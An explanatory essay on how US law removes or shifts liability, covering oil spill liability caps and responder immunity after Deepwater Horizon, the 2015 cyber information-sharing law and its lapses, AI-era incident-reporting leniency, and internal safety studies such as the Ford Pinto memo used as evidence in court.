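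None of these steps changes the Vaccine Injury Table, on which both compensation and immunity under the 1986 Act depend. The table covered sixteen types of vaccine in May 2026. The health secretary can amend it by regulation, so a secretary who distrusts vaccines has considerable power over their manufacturers. Adding an injury would make compensation easier to obtain and could drain the trust fund if the evidence for the injury were weak. Removing a vaccine would end its maker's protection from new suits and could lead to the kind of litigation that drove companies out of the DTP market.

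## Oil spills, where polluters are strictly liable and responders are immune

Vaccine law mostly removes liability. American oil spill law adds liability for the company that spills the oil and removes it for the firms that clean up. It also makes the spiller pay much of what those firms would have owed.

The U.S. Congress spent most of the 1980s debating a new oil spill law. Offshore Engineer's *OPA '90 and Deepwater Horizon* (2026) traces the debate to Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and released about 138 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Congress did not pass the Oil Pollution Act until 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons.

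### What the polluter owes

Under the Act, every ship, well and pipeline has a "responsible party", usually the owner or operator or, for an offshore well, the company that holds the lease. If oil escapes into American waters, the responsible party must pay for the clean-up and other listed losses, however careful it was. These losses include damage to property and natural resources, lost profits, lost tax revenue and the cost of extra public services.

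The Act's liability for lost profits is unusually broad. Courts have traditionally refused to compensate people for lost income when the defendant damaged something they didn't own, but the Act lets fishermen recover income they lose when a spill harms fish in the sea, which they don't own. The Act doesn't cover personal injury, so a worker who falls ill during a clean-up has to sue under ordinary tort law.

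The responsible party has few defences. It escapes liability if it proves that the sole cause of the spill was an act of God, an act of war or the conduct of an unrelated third party. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care, and it cannot blame its own contractors. It loses these defences if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up.

### Caps on damages

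In exchange for strict liability, the Act limits how much the responsible party pays. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the Clean Water Act had limited the owner's liability for federal clean-up costs to $150 per ton, or $15 million, unless the owner was wilfully at fault. The 1990 Act raised the limit to $1,200 per ton, or $120 million, and applied it to clean-up costs and damages together. Congress raised it again in 2006. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2022) then adjusted it for inflation, to $2,500 per ton for large double-hulled tankers, or $250 million for one of this size.

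For offshore wells, the Act caps only damages, so the responsible party pays the whole cost of the clean-up. The cap was $75 million in 1990. The law required the government to adjust it for inflation at least every three years, but the first increase took effect in January 2015, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, or BOEM (2014), raised it to $133.65 million. By BOEM's measure of inflation, the cap had lost 44 percent of its value by then.

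BOEM set the current cap of $167,806,900 in April 2023, in its *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability*. Another adjustment was due by April 2026, but BOEM's *Published Rules* listed none as of July.

A liability cap weakens deterrence in the same way as a driller having too few assets to pay for the harm. Suppose a safety device would lower the chance of a spill that does $2 billion of damage by one percentage point. The device would prevent $20 million in expected damage, but if the cap applies, it would save the driller less than $1.7 million in expected liability for damages, plus any savings in clean-up costs.

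However, the cap often doesn't apply. Under the U.S. Code, the responsible party loses it if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill. A contractor's violation counts too. The cap therefore resembles Florida's protection for certified burners, which also depends on following the rules. It protects a driller planning a risky well less than it appears to, because investigators who examine a blowout closely are quite likely to find that somebody broke a regulation.

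The government can also impose civil penalties, which the cap doesn't limit. The statute's basic rate is up to $1,000 per barrel, before adjustment for inflation, and it triples for gross negligence. At the basic rate, a million-barrel spill could bring $1 billion in penalties, about six times the offshore cap. The money goes to the government, not the victims, but a company has to count these penalties when deciding how much to spend on safety.

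### Proof of funds and the spill fund

Liability for $167.8 million does little to deter a company that has $10 million, so the Act requires proof that the responsible party can pay. The owner of a large ship must show insurance or other resources equal to its liability cap. Offshore drillers face a much weaker rule. According to the U.S. Code's *Subrogation* and the provisions that follow it, a driller in federal waters generally has to show $35 million, and one in state waters $10 million. The government can demand up to $150 million for riskier wells. Congress originally required $150 million for every offshore facility but relaxed the rule in 1996.

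Even the maximum is below the current damages cap, and it must also cover clean-up costs. A company with several wells needs to show only enough for the well with the highest requirement.

In February 2026 BOEM also narrowed what insurers and other guarantors must cover. Its existing forms made a guarantor liable for incidents that occurred on or before the date its cover ended. Under BOEM's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2026), guarantors will be liable only for incidents that begin while their cover is in force. This will probably make insurers more willing to sell cover, because they will no longer risk paying for a leak that started before their cover began. But victims of a slow leak may have to establish when it started before they know which insurer owes them money.

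The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund backs up the insurers. It can pay for a clean-up and compensate people whom the polluter has not paid, then sue the polluter to recover the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* explains that Congress created the fund in 1986 and began financing it in 1990 with a tax of 5 cents on each barrel of oil. The rate later rose to 9 cents.

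Like the vaccine tax, the oil spill tax does not reward safety. It is also unreliable, having lapsed from 1994 to 2006 and from 2018 to 2020, according to The Tax Adviser. It expired again on December 31, 2025 (IRS, 2026).

### Why responders are immune

The 1990 law also amended the Clean Water Act to protect people who respond to spills. The House and Senate negotiators who wrote the final bill said in their report that the risk of liability could deter ship operators and clean-up contractors from responding quickly and aggressively. A clean-up firm faces the same problem as the landowner, because its fee may be tiny compared with the value of the coast it saves, while a mistake could make it liable for part of a disaster that somebody else started.

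The immunity in the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* covers anyone who gives "care, assistance, or advice" in response to a spill or a serious threat of one. It protects an expert who gives bad advice as well as a crew that puts a boom in the wrong place. To qualify, the responder must act consistently with the National Contingency Plan, the federal plan for such emergencies, or as the President otherwise directs. In practice, a federal on-scene coordinator directs the work. For spills at sea, this is usually a Coast Guard officer.

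The responsible party can't claim the immunity, and neither can a responder who is grossly negligent or commits wilful misconduct. The immunity also doesn't cover claims for personal injury or death, or clean-ups under the separate federal law on hazardous waste sites.

A further clause makes the responsible party liable for any damages the responder would owe without the immunity. Suppose a contractor follows the coordinator's instructions but carelessly drags an anchor through an oyster bed, causing $200,000 of damage. The oil company owes the $200,000, and the contractor owes nothing. But if the contractor was grossly negligent, the owner of the oysters can sue the contractor.

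The oyster farmer is therefore better off than the neighbour of a certified burner in Florida, who has to bear the loss from ordinary carelessness. The arrangement also preserves some incentive to be careful. Oil companies must have response plans, with contracts that guarantee enough people and equipment for the worst likely spill. A company that must pay for its contractor's mistakes has a reason to choose a good contractor and supervise it. This incentive is weaker when the federal coordinator, rather than the company, decides what the contractor does.

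States have copied the arrangement. The North Carolina General Statutes, for example, contain nearly the same immunity, the same exceptions for gross negligence and injury, and the same transfer of liability to the responsible party.

The clause shifts to the polluter only the liability that the immunity removes from responders. Because the immunity doesn't cover injuries, Congress apparently expected injured people to sue the responders. MarineLink, a shipping news site, reports that no responder is known to have been held liable under this provision, but several have had to defend suits alleging injury or death through gross negligence. Response firms have sought broader protection for years. Some people in the industry feared that reopening the Act would lead to changes they liked less, while others wanted to preserve the rights of people injured by gross negligence.

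### The Deepwater Horizon clean-up

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on BP's Macondo well. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Responders used about 1.8 million gallons of dispersant to break up the oil. Nearly all of it was Corexit, made by Nalco. Tens of thousands of people worked on the clean-up, including many local fishermen who had lost their usual income.

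Clean-up workers and coastal residents later sued Nalco and the response firms. They said that oil and dispersant had made them ill, that Corexit was unreasonably dangerous and that the firms had failed to protect them properly. These were injury claims, so the Clean Water Act's immunity didn't cover them.

The defendants won anyway, on other grounds. Judge Carl Barbier, who handled most of the spill litigation in federal court in New Orleans, dismissed the claims against Nalco in November 2012. The federal plan listed Corexit among the dispersants responders could use, and federal officials had approved its use in this spill. Barbier held that federal law preempted suits challenging their decision. He was also concerned that such suits might lead manufacturers to refuse to supply dispersant for the next big spill.

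The response firms argued that they shared the government's immunity because they had followed its directions. That immunity came from the discretionary function exception, which also protects the Forest Service from claims that it fought a wildfire badly. Barbier accepted both this defence and preemption. According to HWCG, a consortium of oil companies that keeps equipment ready for deepwater blowouts, he dismissed about 20,000 claims on February 16, 2016, and left 11 unresolved. He dismissed the rest in August.

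These rulings gave the responders much of the protection that Congress had withheld. But they didn't transfer the responders' liability to BP, as the statute does for damaged oyster beds. An injured worker could still sue BP but had to prove a case against BP itself.

BP had already agreed to a medical settlement, which the court approved in January 2013. The settlement paid clean-up workers and some residents for specified illnesses. In return, they gave up their claims against the response firms and most of their claims against BP. An Associated Press investigation in 2024 found that the settlement had paid about $67 million and that nearly 80 percent of recipients got no more than $1,300 each.

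People whose illnesses appeared later or who had opted out of the settlement could sue BP separately, but the Associated Press found that courts had dismissed all but a handful of about 4,800 such suits. The plaintiffs had to prove that the spill had caused their illnesses, and they had little chance of doing so because hardly anyone had measured each worker's exposure to oil or dispersant.

The people left without a remedy were therefore mostly workers and residents who were seriously ill but could not prove the cause. Some presumably became ill for other reasons. Holding the responders liable would not have helped many of the rest, because they would have had to prove causation in those claims too. A compensation programme that presumed causation for listed illnesses, as the vaccine programme does, would have helped more. So would a rule requiring responders to monitor workers' exposure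 in return for immunity.

The firms responded in 2010 even though the statute left them exposed to injury claims. They may have relied on BP to cover their legal costs, or not thought about injury claims at all. HWCG argues that after years of expensive litigation, responders may hesitate next time. It belongs to a coalition that wants Congress to extend the immunity to exposure claims, keep the exception for gross negligence and leave the responsible party liable. HWCG's members would benefit from this change, and HWCG gives no example of a responder who stayed away. But the coalition's proposal is better for injured workers than the immunity the courts granted, because somebody would still be liable for the responders' mistakes.

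### Making one company pay for everything

BP was a responsible party that could pay. Soon after the spill, it announced that it would not rely on the $75 million cap. The cap would not have protected it anyway, because Barbier ruled in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. The spill has cost BP more than $65 billion. MarineLink's *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026) reports that BP has put $6.1 billion into a trust for what it still owes, mainly to the federal government and the five Gulf states.

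In Offshore Engineer, the maritime lawyer Jeffrey Lewis calls the Oil Pollution Act "a law that worked better than anyone could have imagined." It worked well partly because BP was wealthy. If a company with $100 million had drilled the same well, it would have gone bankrupt, and taxpayers and victims would have borne nearly all the losses.

To deal with such companies, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) propose a two-tier system in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*. It would replace the existing limits, which they call "ridiculously low relative to the magnitudes of possible losses."

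The first tier is strict liability without a cap for one company that the law identifies in advance, which for an offshore well would be the operator. The operator would owe all compensatory damages, even if a contractor was at fault, but could require its contractors to reimburse it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the operator can supervise contractors better than a regulator can, because it has the expertise and knows what is happening on the rig. They would not allow punitive damages, since nobody can hide a disaster of this kind.

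The operator would have to show that it could pay for most disasters before it could drill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest the industry's worst loss so far as a starting point for the amount. For deepwater drilling in the Gulf, they use $20 billion, the size of the fund that BP set up after the spill. That is over 500 times the $35 million that the law now generally requires.

The second tier is a tax on the expected losses that the company could not pay. Suppose a driller can pay $20 billion, and its well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $60 billion disaster. The driller could not pay $40 billion of that, so the expected unpaid loss is $40 million a year. If it has to pay this amount every year, it bears the full expected cost of a disaster that it could not pay for in full. The money would go into a fund for victims.

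The government probably doesn't know that the chance is one in 1,000. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore suggest asking insurers or other oil companies to bid for a small share of the risk, such as 5 percent of any loss above $20 billion. In the example, that share has an expected cost of $2 million a year. If the lowest bid is $2 million, the driller pays 20 times as much, or $40 million, of which $2 million goes to the bidder and $38 million is tax. If the driller then installs equipment that halves the chance of a blowout, the bid should fall to $1 million, which saves the driller $20 million a year.

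This is an ingenious way to use private knowledge, but it depends on bidders who can tell how safe the well is. Like compulsory insurance, the tax gives a driller little reason to take precautions that outsiders can't observe. Bidders will also want extra compensation for taking on the risk of a rare and enormous loss, and the formula multiplies that extra by 20. If only a few companies understand the risk well enough to bid, they may also bid high to burden a competitor. The government would have to check the winning bidder's finances as well as the driller's, because 5 percent of $40 billion is $2 billion.

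Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a high financial threshold would reduce competition and might exclude the most efficient drillers. They accept this because a low threshold attracts small companies with little to lose. They would keep safety inspections but rely on them less, since regulators earn less than industry engineers and have less information. But the tax also requires considerable expertise from the government, which would have to set the threshold, run the auctions and judge whether the results were plausible.

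The system would fit easily with responder immunity, because the operator would already be liable for everything. Unlike current law, it would also bar victims from directly suing contractors who helped cause the blowout. The operator's contracts would then have to give those contractors a reason to be careful. If an operator agreed to bear all the losses, perhaps in exchange for a lower price, the contractor would risk only its reputation by being careless.

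Congress has not adopted anything like this. In July 2010, while there was still oil in the Gulf, the House passed a bill to abolish the cap on damages for offshore spills, but the Senate never voted on it.

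## Sharing information about cyberattacks

A company that finds hackers in its network can often keep the attack secret, whereas an oil company cannot hide a large spill. Other companies would benefit from a warning, because attackers tend to reuse the same tools, servers and software flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages such warnings by protecting the companies that give them from certain lawsuits. This protection covers little more than watching for threats and sharing information about them, so it is much narrower than the protection vaccine makers receive.

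### Why companies keep quiet

Suppose a bank discovers that hackers broke in through a flaw in its payroll software, and identifies the server they used. If it warns 200 other firms that use the software, each avoids an expected loss of $10,000, so the warning is worth $2 million to them. The bank gets almost none of this, apart from some goodwill and perhaps a useful warning in return. If its lawyers expect the warning to add $50,000 to its legal costs, the bank saves money by saying nothing. It is in the same position as the landowner who would pay for the damage if a controlled burn escaped, while the neighbours get most of the benefit of burning.

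These legal costs could arise in several ways. The bank's records of the attack may contain customers' names and messages, and privacy and wiretapping laws restrict what it can pass on. Its contract with the software supplier may require it to keep details of the product confidential. If the other firms are competitors, regularly sharing information might lead to an antitrust claim.

The warning could also show that the bank had been careless. If the supplier had released a fix six months earlier and the bank had never installed it, customers who lost money could use the warning to help prove negligence, as plaintiffs often do with a defendant's own documents.

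Privacy, contract and antitrust claims would arise from the sharing itself. A negligence claim would arise from the bank's poor security, and sharing would only make that claim easier to prove. The 2015 Act addresses the claims about sharing but not the negligence claim.

Some fears about sharing were exaggerated even before the Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to violate antitrust law. But even a small legal risk can deter a company that gains little from sharing.

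### What the Act protects

The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the federal government. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat. It could be the address of the hackers' server, a security flaw, a trick for getting employees to reveal their passwords, or a description of the data the hackers stole. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or limits an attack, such as a filter that blocks messages from that server. The definition excludes measures that would seriously damage somebody else's system, so a company cannot use the Act to justify hacking its attackers.

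Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is personal and that is not directly related to the threat. It can review the material itself or use software designed for the purpose. If the hackers sent messages from an employee's hijacked account, for example, the bank could probably share the name of the account, but it would have to remove a list of other employees' salaries from the same file.

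If a company follows these rules, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against it for sharing or receiving indicators. The same protection applies when it monitors its own network for threats. A company that shares indicators with the federal government must generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected. A separate clause exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, although competitors still can't use them to fix prices.

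The Act also limits what the government can do with the information. Members of the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and a trade secret keeps its legal protection when a company shares it. Governments may not use an indicator submitted under the Act to take enforcement action over a company's "lawful activities." That wording may not reassure a company that thinks it has broken a security rule.

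The bank's customers can still sue it for failing to install the repair. The Act bars suits over the warning, but the customers would be suing over the break-in, and they can demand the bank's internal records as they could in any other case. The Act also doesn't protect a company that causes damage by using a defensive measure. It creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning.

The Act removes liability more precisely than most malpractice reforms, which reduce liability for good and bad medicine alike. The bank mitigates risk when it warns others, but it may have created risk by neglecting its own security, and the Act treats the two separately.

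A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. In March 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned organisations about a flaw in widely used web software. Equifax, a credit bureau, received the warning but failed to repair all its systems. Hackers then used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Liability for poor security gives companies a reason to act on the warnings they receive, so abolishing that liability could make sharing less useful even if it led to more sharing.

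### The cost to privacy

Privacy groups opposed the Act in 2015 because they feared it would give the government a new source of personal data. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon called it a surveillance bill by another name. The government can use information shared under the Act for some purposes besides cybersecurity, including investigating certain crimes and responding to threats of death or serious injury.

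The immunity disadvantages the people whose data a company shares. Suppose the bank's software fails to remove some customers' messages from the data it sends to the government. If the bank set up the software as the Act requires, those customers probably can't sue. They are like the neighbours of a certified burner in Florida, except that they may never find out what happened. The Act has no fund to compensate them.

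The harm to privacy is probably small for most indicators, because a server address or a piece of malicious code reveals little about anyone. The privacy objection is stronger against the rule on what companies must remove. A company has to remove only information it knows to be personal, so it has little reason to look harder than the Act requires. Congress could impose a stricter duty to remove personal information without exposing companies to suits over sharing purely technical information.

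### Two lapses

The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The table shows when it was in force.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| Up to September 30, 2025 | In force for its original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Extended |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed during a brief partial shutdown |
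| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Extended |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended by a stopgap law approved on September 2 |

News reports disagree about the number of lapses. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two, which matches these dates. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) says the Act has lapsed "a handful of times." Matishak also reports that on December 8, three days before the latest deadline, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until March 19, 2027, and extend the Act again. Congress had not passed it when the report appeared.

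In principle, the lapses are a natural experiment. If fear of lawsuits keeps companies from sharing information, they should have shared less when the protection lapsed and more when it returned. Industry groups and federal officials had warned that a lapse could discourage companies from reporting breaches and disrupt the real-time exchange of intelligence (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

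There is much less evidence about what actually happened. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about threats. A year after the Act first expired, he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

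Daniel is well placed to notice a collapse in sharing, but he is relying on his impression rather than on measurements. His members have already decided that sharing is worthwhile, and many have built it into their business. Like the landowners who burn regularly, they may have accepted the legal risk. A company that has never shared anything may be more sensitive to liability, but it is hard to observe what such a company withholds.

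Even exact figures would be difficult to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a shutdown that sent home many of the federal employees who handle threat information, so the shutdown, rather than fear of lawsuits, could have caused any fall in sharing during those six weeks. The second lapse lasted only a few days. Companies also had reason to expect Congress to restore the protection, perhaps retroactively. One bill introduced during the first lapse would have covered anything shared in the gap. The Act also continued to protect information that companies had shared before it expired.

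Daniel told Roll Call that the federal government was also sending fewer alerts and adding context to only some of the software flaws it catalogued. He attributed both changes to smaller budgets and fewer staff. A company that received less information in return might reasonably stop sharing its own.

Better figures come from a period when the Act was continuously in force. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. A major reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. Liability protection did not change during that period, so it isn't enough on its own to sustain sharing.

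The 93 percent figure counts indicators regardless of their value, though a single description of a new flaw can be more useful than a million old server addresses. It also leaves out what companies share privately with one another, which the Act protects too. But it supports the objection that companies may share little through the government's system even when the law protects them, perhaps because they don't trust the system or find most of the information it provides useless.

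On this evidence, the Act probably makes a modest difference. Even a small increase in useful warnings could justify keeping it, because it removes little liability. It doesn't prevent the victims of a break-in from suing the company that let the hackers in.

### The fight over renewal

Few members of Congress openly object to the liability protection. The obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it came with an amendment forbidding the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He has been angry that federal officials tried to influence what the platforms removed, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

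Paul's amendment has little to do with the Act, which covers technical information about attacks. Some of the efforts the amendment addresses came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the Act. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act.

Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act until 2035. A House committee unanimously approved a similar bill in 2025, but the full House has not voted on it. The Trump administration also wants to renew the Act for several years. In November 2026, a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes (Starks,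 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

The dispute may become easier to settle in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects the committee to be led by Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills.

An expiry date can be useful in a law that removes liability because it forces Congress to reconsider whether the immunity is still needed. Congress has not had to do this for the vaccine immunity of 1986. But the deadline in the information-sharing law also let Paul demand something unrelated in exchange for renewal. A company deciding whether to spend money on a sharing system would want to know that the protection will last longer than a few months.

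Daniel favours a medium-length renewal, which would give Congress time to update the Act for artificial intelligence. He thinks the Act's definitions already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like them to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers.

### Leniency from regulators

While Congress argued over the Act, the White House looked for other ways to encourage reporting. On November 12, 2026, its AI task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

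According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the task force then urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. The task force also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication, and for more protection of critical infrastructure operators from punitive action by regulators.

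A presidential memo followed on December 7. It told agencies to "immediately review" their policies on flaws, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies that report a flaw remain responsible for repairing it.

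Reports differ on what the memo's 12-month period means. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, writes that agencies should spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, describes it as a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. On either account, the memo does not give every company that reports an incident a year of leniency. A company would have to wait to see what its regulator offered.

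The president has considerable power over federal regulators. An agency can reduce a penalty, rewrite its own rules, or decide not to pursue a company. But it generally cannot stop a customer from suing under state law, because that right doesn't belong to the federal government. Usually only legislation can take that right away, as Congress did for vaccine makers. The memo also doesn't bind state attorneys general, who enforce state laws on data security.

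The Equifax case shows how much this distinction can matter. In 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by regulators, states and consumers. Of that, $100 million was a federal penalty, and at least $300 million went to a fund for consumers, who could have sued even if every federal agency had been lenient.

A promise of leniency may not last, either. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so the next administration could still pursue a company that reports an incident in 2027. Formally changing an agency's rules would protect companies more reliably than a policy of not enforcing them, but it takes longer.

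For these reasons, the memo may do little to persuade a company that mainly fears lawsuits from its customers. It could do more to persuade a bank or an electric utility, whose regulator inspects it regularly and can order expensive changes. Such a company may worry more about years of closer supervision than about one fine.

### Cover for poor security

The main danger of regulatory leniency is that it could reward companies for neglecting their security. Suppose a utility learns of a flaw that would cost $3 million to repair. If reporting the flaw protects the utility from penalties for a year, it might report the flaw and put off the repair. To prevent this, the memo keeps companies responsible for repairs, but that responsibility has little effect if the regulator has promised not to enforce it.

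Agencies could avoid this problem by attaching conditions. A regulator might waive the penalty only if the company repairs the flaw within 30 days and shares the technical details with others that use the same software. These conditions would work like Florida's for certified burners. The waiver would also exclude companies that report only after journalists or customers have discovered the attack.

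The task force justified flexibility partly by arguing that AI may have made existing security standards outdated. This is a fair reason not to punish a company that met every standard and still suffered an attack, but it doesn't justify taking less care. Under Hand's formula, more precautions are worthwhile when an attack is more likely, so stronger attackers are a reason to raise the standards.

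The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, makes a related argument in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, which criticises a Senate bill that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. EPIC argues that such a law would be especially dangerous when AI systems are finding software flaws so quickly. The objection has little force against the 2015 Act, which leaves companies liable for bad security. It would apply to any attempt to extend the memo's leniency to private lawsuits, unless the new law protected only the report.

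It is also unclear which companies the task force meant to help. Newsroom America describes them as companies affected by AI-driven attacks. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) says the advice covers AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. Leniency for the second group would be harder to justify because, besides encouraging them to report, it would protect the companies that created the danger.

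The alternative to rewarding voluntary reports is to require them. In 2022, Congress directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours. The law bars lawsuits over submitting a required report but leaves companies liable for the incident itself. The AI task force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

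A reporting duty covers companies that would never volunteer information, including those with the most to hide. But it works best for events that are easy to define, such as a break-in that shuts down a power plant. A law can't as easily require a bank to share its guess about which server the hackers will use next, and a company that fears liability can comply while revealing as little as possible.

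## Internal safety studies used as evidence in court

A company can report a danger only after finding it, and looking for dangers creates documents that an injured person can later demand. The most famous example is a memo about fires in car crashes that Ford wrote for a regulator in 1973. Many people mistake it for the calculation that led Ford to sell the Pinto, a small car, with a fuel tank it knew to be dangerous, but the memo concerned a different kind of crash.

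### The Ford Pinto memo

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, was considering a rule to limit fuel leaks when cars roll over. Ford opposed the rule with an analysis of its costs and benefits, which the magazine Mother Jones later printed in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total of about $49.5 million. The necessary changes would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million. These figures covered the whole industry, not just Ford.

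Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) presented this kind of analysis as the reason Ford waited eight years to improve the Pinto. But the memo didn't cover fires in rear-end collisions, for which the Pinto was notorious. The best-known Pinto lawsuit also arose from a crash in May 1972, before Ford wrote the memo.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that the memo did have a serious flaw. He describes its $200,000 figure as the typical court compensation for a death, which mainly replaces lost income. The figure also matched an estimate that NHTSA had published in 1972. Economists prefer the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people accept or pay for small changes in risk. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $910 a year for taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department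 of Transportation was using $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote.

By Ford's numbers, the changes would have been worthwhile if each death were valued at more than about $690,000. A modern value of life of $9.1 million is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 dollars, so the same calculation using that value would have favoured the rule.

In the 1972 crash, a stalled Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs used the rollover memo to portray Ford as callous. But the California Court of Appeal, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), relied on other evidence when it described what Ford's managers knew.

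Ford's crash tests had shown that a collision at 21 miles an hour could puncture the tank. According to the court, changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour. In April 1971, managers had discussed a report on how much Ford could save by postponing improvements to its fuel systems. These were also internal safety studies, and they were more damaging than the memo because they concerned the actual defect.

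It is less clear that the Pinto was unusually dangerous overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on research by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, cites 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally. In a separate comparison of rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto's fatality rate was about a fifth higher than that of similar cars.

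### Why it can pay not to look

Suppose a maker of home batteries tests a part that might overheat and finds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that would do $2 million of harm, an expected loss of $20 per battery. A safer part would cost an extra $50. Under Hand's formula, the maker isn't negligent if it keeps the old part. But when a house burns down, the owner's lawyer can show the jury a memo in which the company predicted such fires and decided not to spend $50 per battery to prevent them. The lawyer would have no such memo to use against a competitor that never tested the part.

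The memo helps the owner prove that the maker could have foreseen the fire, which a negligence claim usually requires. Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which generally require proof that the defendant meant to cause harm or consciously disregarded a danger. A company that didn't know of the danger can therefore avoid punitive damages even when strict liability makes it compensate the victims.

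The maker still has a good reason to run the test if it might find a problem that is cheap to fix. The legal risk is greatest when the test reveals a danger that is not worth removing, or one in products customers already own.

Jurors see the victim but not the thousands of customers who had no accident. Judge Frank Easterbrook, whom Viscusi quotes, observed that an injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability." In a case over fuel tanks on General Motors trucks, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew," meaning that the company had known of the danger. That jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch, after hearing that a better one would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling.

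The largest award, $4.8 billion in 1999, followed a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973 a GM engineer had valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that valuing each life at $7 million would have raised the estimated benefit to about $77 per car.

Judges later reduced or overturned many of these awards. The Malibu award fell to around $1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the punitive damages against Chrysler. But a company deciding whether to commission a study also has to consider the publicity and the fact that it might settle before any appeal.

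Viscusi suspects that GM learned from such cases to avoid studying safety. GM told employees not to use words such as "defect," "dangerous" and even "safety" in reports. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, described a "GM nod," in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen but nobody intended to do it. In 2007 GM estimated that it would cost $100 million to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. It did not recall them until 2014. GM attributed 13 deaths to the defect, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had approved 50 death claims.

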